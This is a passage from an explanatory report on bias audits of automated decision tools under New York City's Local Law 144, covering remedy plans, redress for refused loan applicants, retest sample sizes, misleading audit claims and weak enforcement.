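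New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires the city's technology department to study how automated tools affect the hiring and work of city employees, but it doesn't require anyone to change a tool.

### What the law achieved

Local Law 144 did make public information that companies had kept to themselves about how hiring tools treat different groups, which applicants usually had no way to look up. Wright and colleagues describe it as the world's first law to require companies to conduct and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. Anyone can now compare 116 audits in an open dataset.

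Much of the evidence against the law comes from disclosures that the law requires. Gerchick and colleagues could count the missing data only because auditors had to disclose them. The 32 companies that the city and the Comptroller's auditors reviewed came from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, which had tracked down the published audits. If the audits had been confidential, nobody outside the department could have discovered how little it was finding.

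This is a good argument for requiring publication, but not for this form of audit. A published ratio based on random scores or other employers' applicants can mislead people more than no ratio would. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers send each audit to the enforcing agency before using a tool, and that the agency publish all audits in one place, in a standard machine-readable format, and keep old ones available. These changes would cost little compared with the audits themselves and would make it much easier to find employers that had filed nothing.

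### From a finding to a remedy

Local Law 144 requires no action on a bad result, so an employer can publish the same low ratio every year. An ordinary audit should end with the company deciding, for each serious finding, whether to fix the system, restrict its use or withdraw it.

Fixing the system is enough when the cause is clear and the harm can wait for the repair. Restricting its use makes sense when a serious fault affects only some cases. For instance, the lender could keep its automatic approvals and require a second officer to check every refusal between 40 and 60. Withdrawing the system is appropriate when the fault is serious and nobody knows its cause, or when the system has the wrong target, since better data won't fix that. The company must also consider what will replace the system. When Amsterdam abandoned its welfare model, it returned to caseworkers who had biases of their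 own.

A plan for the lender's first three findings might look like this:

| Finding | At once | Lasting remedy | Owner and deadline | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Officers' approvals | A second officer checks each refusal in the middle band | Written rules for approval, and training | Chief risk officer, 3 months | Approval rates at the same scores, on new applications |
| 2. Appeals | Move open appeals to new officers | Software stops officers from deciding appeals against their own refusals | Head of appeals, 1 month | 50 new appeals |
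| 3. Recorded income | Correct the ten files | Check more files, then repair the form if the fault is common | Head of data, 2 months | Match rate of at least 97% |

Each finding should have one owner, a named person with the authority and budget to fix it. If "the lending department" owns a finding, each manager can assume that another is dealing with it. The person who makes the repair shouldn't conduct the retest.

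**Redress.** A repair helps future applicants but not those the lender has already refused. In the middle band, officers refused 1,600 people in group B. At group A's approval rate, 600 of them would have received loans, but the lender can't tell which 600 from the totals and would have to review the files again. Reviewing only group B's files could be unlawful, because it would treat applicants differently by group. It would be safer to review all 4,600 refusals in the band, including the 3,000 in group A. At 30 minutes each, this would take 2,300 hours, more than one officer's working year.

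The lender should contact these people itself, since those who never appealed may need the review most. Each should receive a new decision from a different officer, based on their finances at the time of the first decision. Anyone who qualified should be offered a loan on the original terms if they can still afford it. Some will have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate. A person who borrowed $10,000 at 19% instead of the lender's 9% has paid roughly $1,000 a year extra, which the lender could refund. The lender should also correct anything it told a credit agency about the refusal.

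Redress on this scale is possible. Gibson Dunn reports that in January 2026 the city reached a settlement of more than $5 million with food delivery platforms over alleged breaches of minimum pay rules. One company agreed to reinstate up to 10,000 workers whose accounts it had allegedly closed wrongly, and the settlement included monthly reporting so that the department could spot new violations. The case came from a regulator enforcing pay law, not from an audit of an algorithm.

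### Retests and new audits

A retest can need far more cases than the original test. The auditor could detect the officers' 30-point gap with 100 files from each group. Suppose the lender trains its officers and the auditor then checks another 100 files from each group and finds no gap at all, with approval rates of 50% in both. The 95% confidence interval would still run from about −14 to 14 points, so the lender might be well outside its limit of 5 points. To get the margin down to 5 points, the auditor would need n files from each group, where:

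1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n + 0.5 × 0.5 / n) = 0.05

This gives an n of about 770. About 167 people in group B reach the officers each month, so even if the auditor used every new case, the lender would have to wait almost five months after the repair for enough cases to judge whether the problem was solved. The paired test with fictional files could provide an earlier indication.

A fixed annual audit isn't enough for a system that changes. Under Local Law 144, an employer could replace its model the day after an audit and wait almost a year for the next one. Gerchick and colleagues found that 2024 reports often lacked a version number, so readers couldn't tell whether a ratio had changed because the tool had. Some 2024 reports also appeared to use data from the same period as the previous year's reports. The researchers could find 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports they had found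 for 2023.

The lender should therefore agree in advance which events will trigger new tests, without waiting for the annual date:

| Event | What the auditor repeats |
|---|---|
| A new model version or cut-off | Reproduction of scores, accuracy and comparison of groups |
| A new data supplier, or a merger of banks | Checks of recorded inputs against documents |
| A new kind of applicant, such as students | Accuracy and calibration for that group |
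| A gap that stays above its usual range for several months | Separate tests of the model and the officers |
| A cluster of similar complaints or successful appeals | A review of the files concerned, then a wider sample |
| An update to a language model that summarises documents | The fixed set of applications, with repeated runs |

Someone also has to check whether the organisation did what it promised. The state Comptroller's office followed up on an earlier audit of how New York City governs its own use of AI. *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (McDonough, 2026) reports that the city had only partly implemented recommendations from 2023. Without the follow-up, the public would not have known how much of that work remained undone three years later.

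### Audits as reassurance

Companies often want an audit so that they can tell customers it went well. When Local Law 144 took effect, some news outlets wrongly reported that employers would have to prove their software was free of racial and gender bias. Vendors had an obvious reason not to correct the error.

Gerchick and colleagues found several sweeping claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit didn't appear to give the number of applicants in each group. Another tool's dashboard rated every result green, using only test data. One auditor declared that tools had "passed", including in audits where it didn't know the race or sex of the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on any point.

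A legal pass mark would stop auditors from inventing their own and give employers a clear reason to act, but it would also reward manipulation. If a ratio of 0.80 counted as a pass, an employer at 0.78 could pool its data with a higher-scoring employer's, or try different periods until one gave 0.81. An employer at 0.81 could then advertise its tool as fair, even though a few missing records could reverse the result.

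A low ratio would be more useful as a trigger for action than a high one is as a certificate. The law could require any employer with a ratio below 0.80 to investigate, publish an explanation and retest, without approving those above it. Gerchick and colleagues suggest published guidelines for how auditors draw conclusions from their results, so that "passed" would at least have a common meaning. The lender's contract could add a simpler rule that any public statement about the audit must link to the public report and name the parts of the system tested. "An auditor tested three of nine parts of our lending system and found a serious fault in one" is accurate, while "Independently audited for fairness" would leave out the audit's limited scope and the fault it found.

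### Who can compel action

An auditor can report a fault and refuse to endorse a misleading summary, but usually can't order a repair. That power belongs to the company's board, a regulator or a court. In New York, enforcement is split awkwardly between two city agencies. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can penalise an employer that has no audit, but Local Law 144 gives it no power over an employer whose audit shows a severe disparity. The Commission on Human Rights enforces the law against discrimination and could act on the disparity, but it may never see the audit unless someone passes it on.

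In practice, the penalties may not deter violations. At $1,500 a day, a single violation could cost an employer about $547,500 over a year. But an employer that thinks it has a 1% chance of being caught would expect to lose $5,475, which may be less than the price of an audit. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published their study in June 2025.

Individuals could fill part of the gap if they had a right to sue. In October 2026 the NYC Mayor's Office announced a proposal to let New Yorkers sue companies over unfair business practices (*Mayor Mamdani to Introduce POWER Act*, 2026), and in November WilmerHale listed it as pending. A rejected applicant would still need evidence, and a published audit might supply some of it.

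Federal support for such cases has weakened. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, writes that the Trump administration is attacking the disparate-impact rule, which in hiring depends on whether a test measures what the job requires. Burrows notes that the rule remains in the Civil Rights Act. Workers can still use it, but they can rely less on a federal agency to bring the case for them.

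No law requires the example lender to commission an audit, so before it knows the results, the lender should decide who can force it to act on them. Its board could require the chief risk officer to report on every overdue repair, authorise the auditor to tell the regulator if a serious one is more than 60 days late, and commit to publishing the result of each retest. Managers will find these terms much easier to accept before the auditor has found anything.
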